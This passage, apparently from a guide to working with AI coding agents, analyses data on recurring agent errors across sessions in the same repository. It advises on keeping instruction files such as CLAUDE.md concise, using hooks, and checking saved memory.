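A restart clears the conversation but may not remove the cause of the problem. In Tang and colleagues' data, 51.9% of sessions with at least one episode of misalignment were followed by a session with misalignment in the same repository, compared with 33.6% of sessions without any.

This is a correlation, and it could arise even if one session had no effect on the next. Suppose half of all repositories are difficult and have trouble in 60% of sessions, while the other half have it in 20%. The chance of trouble after a troubled session is then

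$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 50\%$$

and the chance after a trouble-free session is 33%. Those invented rates nearly reproduce the real figures. A repository may be difficult because its code is confusing, its tests are out of date or its developer writes vague requests. Developers may also carry an unfinished hard task into the next session. So the data don't show that restarting fails, or that restarting causes more trouble.

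The same kind of problem also tends to recur. When two neighbouring sessions both had problems, malformed commands were about four times as common as expected in the second if they had occurred in the first. If an agent keeps using commands that the user's shell doesn't accept, starting a new session doesn't give it any instruction to stop.

Lessons written in a standing instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, carry over to new sessions. Anthropic's engineers recommend telling Claude to add a rule to the file after every correction, but a few months of this could easily make the file too long. The company's best-practice guide warns that Claude ignores instructions when that happens, and advises deleting any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes.

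A reasonable compromise is to add a lesson only if it applies to many tasks and the agent can't easily find it in the code. "This project uses PowerShell" meets both conditions. "Reset links last 3600 seconds" meets neither, and would mislead the agent if the shop later changed the limit. If agents kept confusing expiry times with cache settings, the developer might add "Expiry times for links and sign-ins are in `auth/`; `config/cache.py` affects only cached pages".

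Sometimes it's better to fix the project than to add another rule. The outdated reset-link test helped hide the mistake in the shop, and correcting it protects future sessions. For actions that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points.

Claude Code's auto-memory feature can also carry corrections and preferences from one session to the next. If a new session goes straight back to the cache, the developer should check both the instruction file and what the agent has saved, using the `/memory` command, because a mistake in either would carry over.
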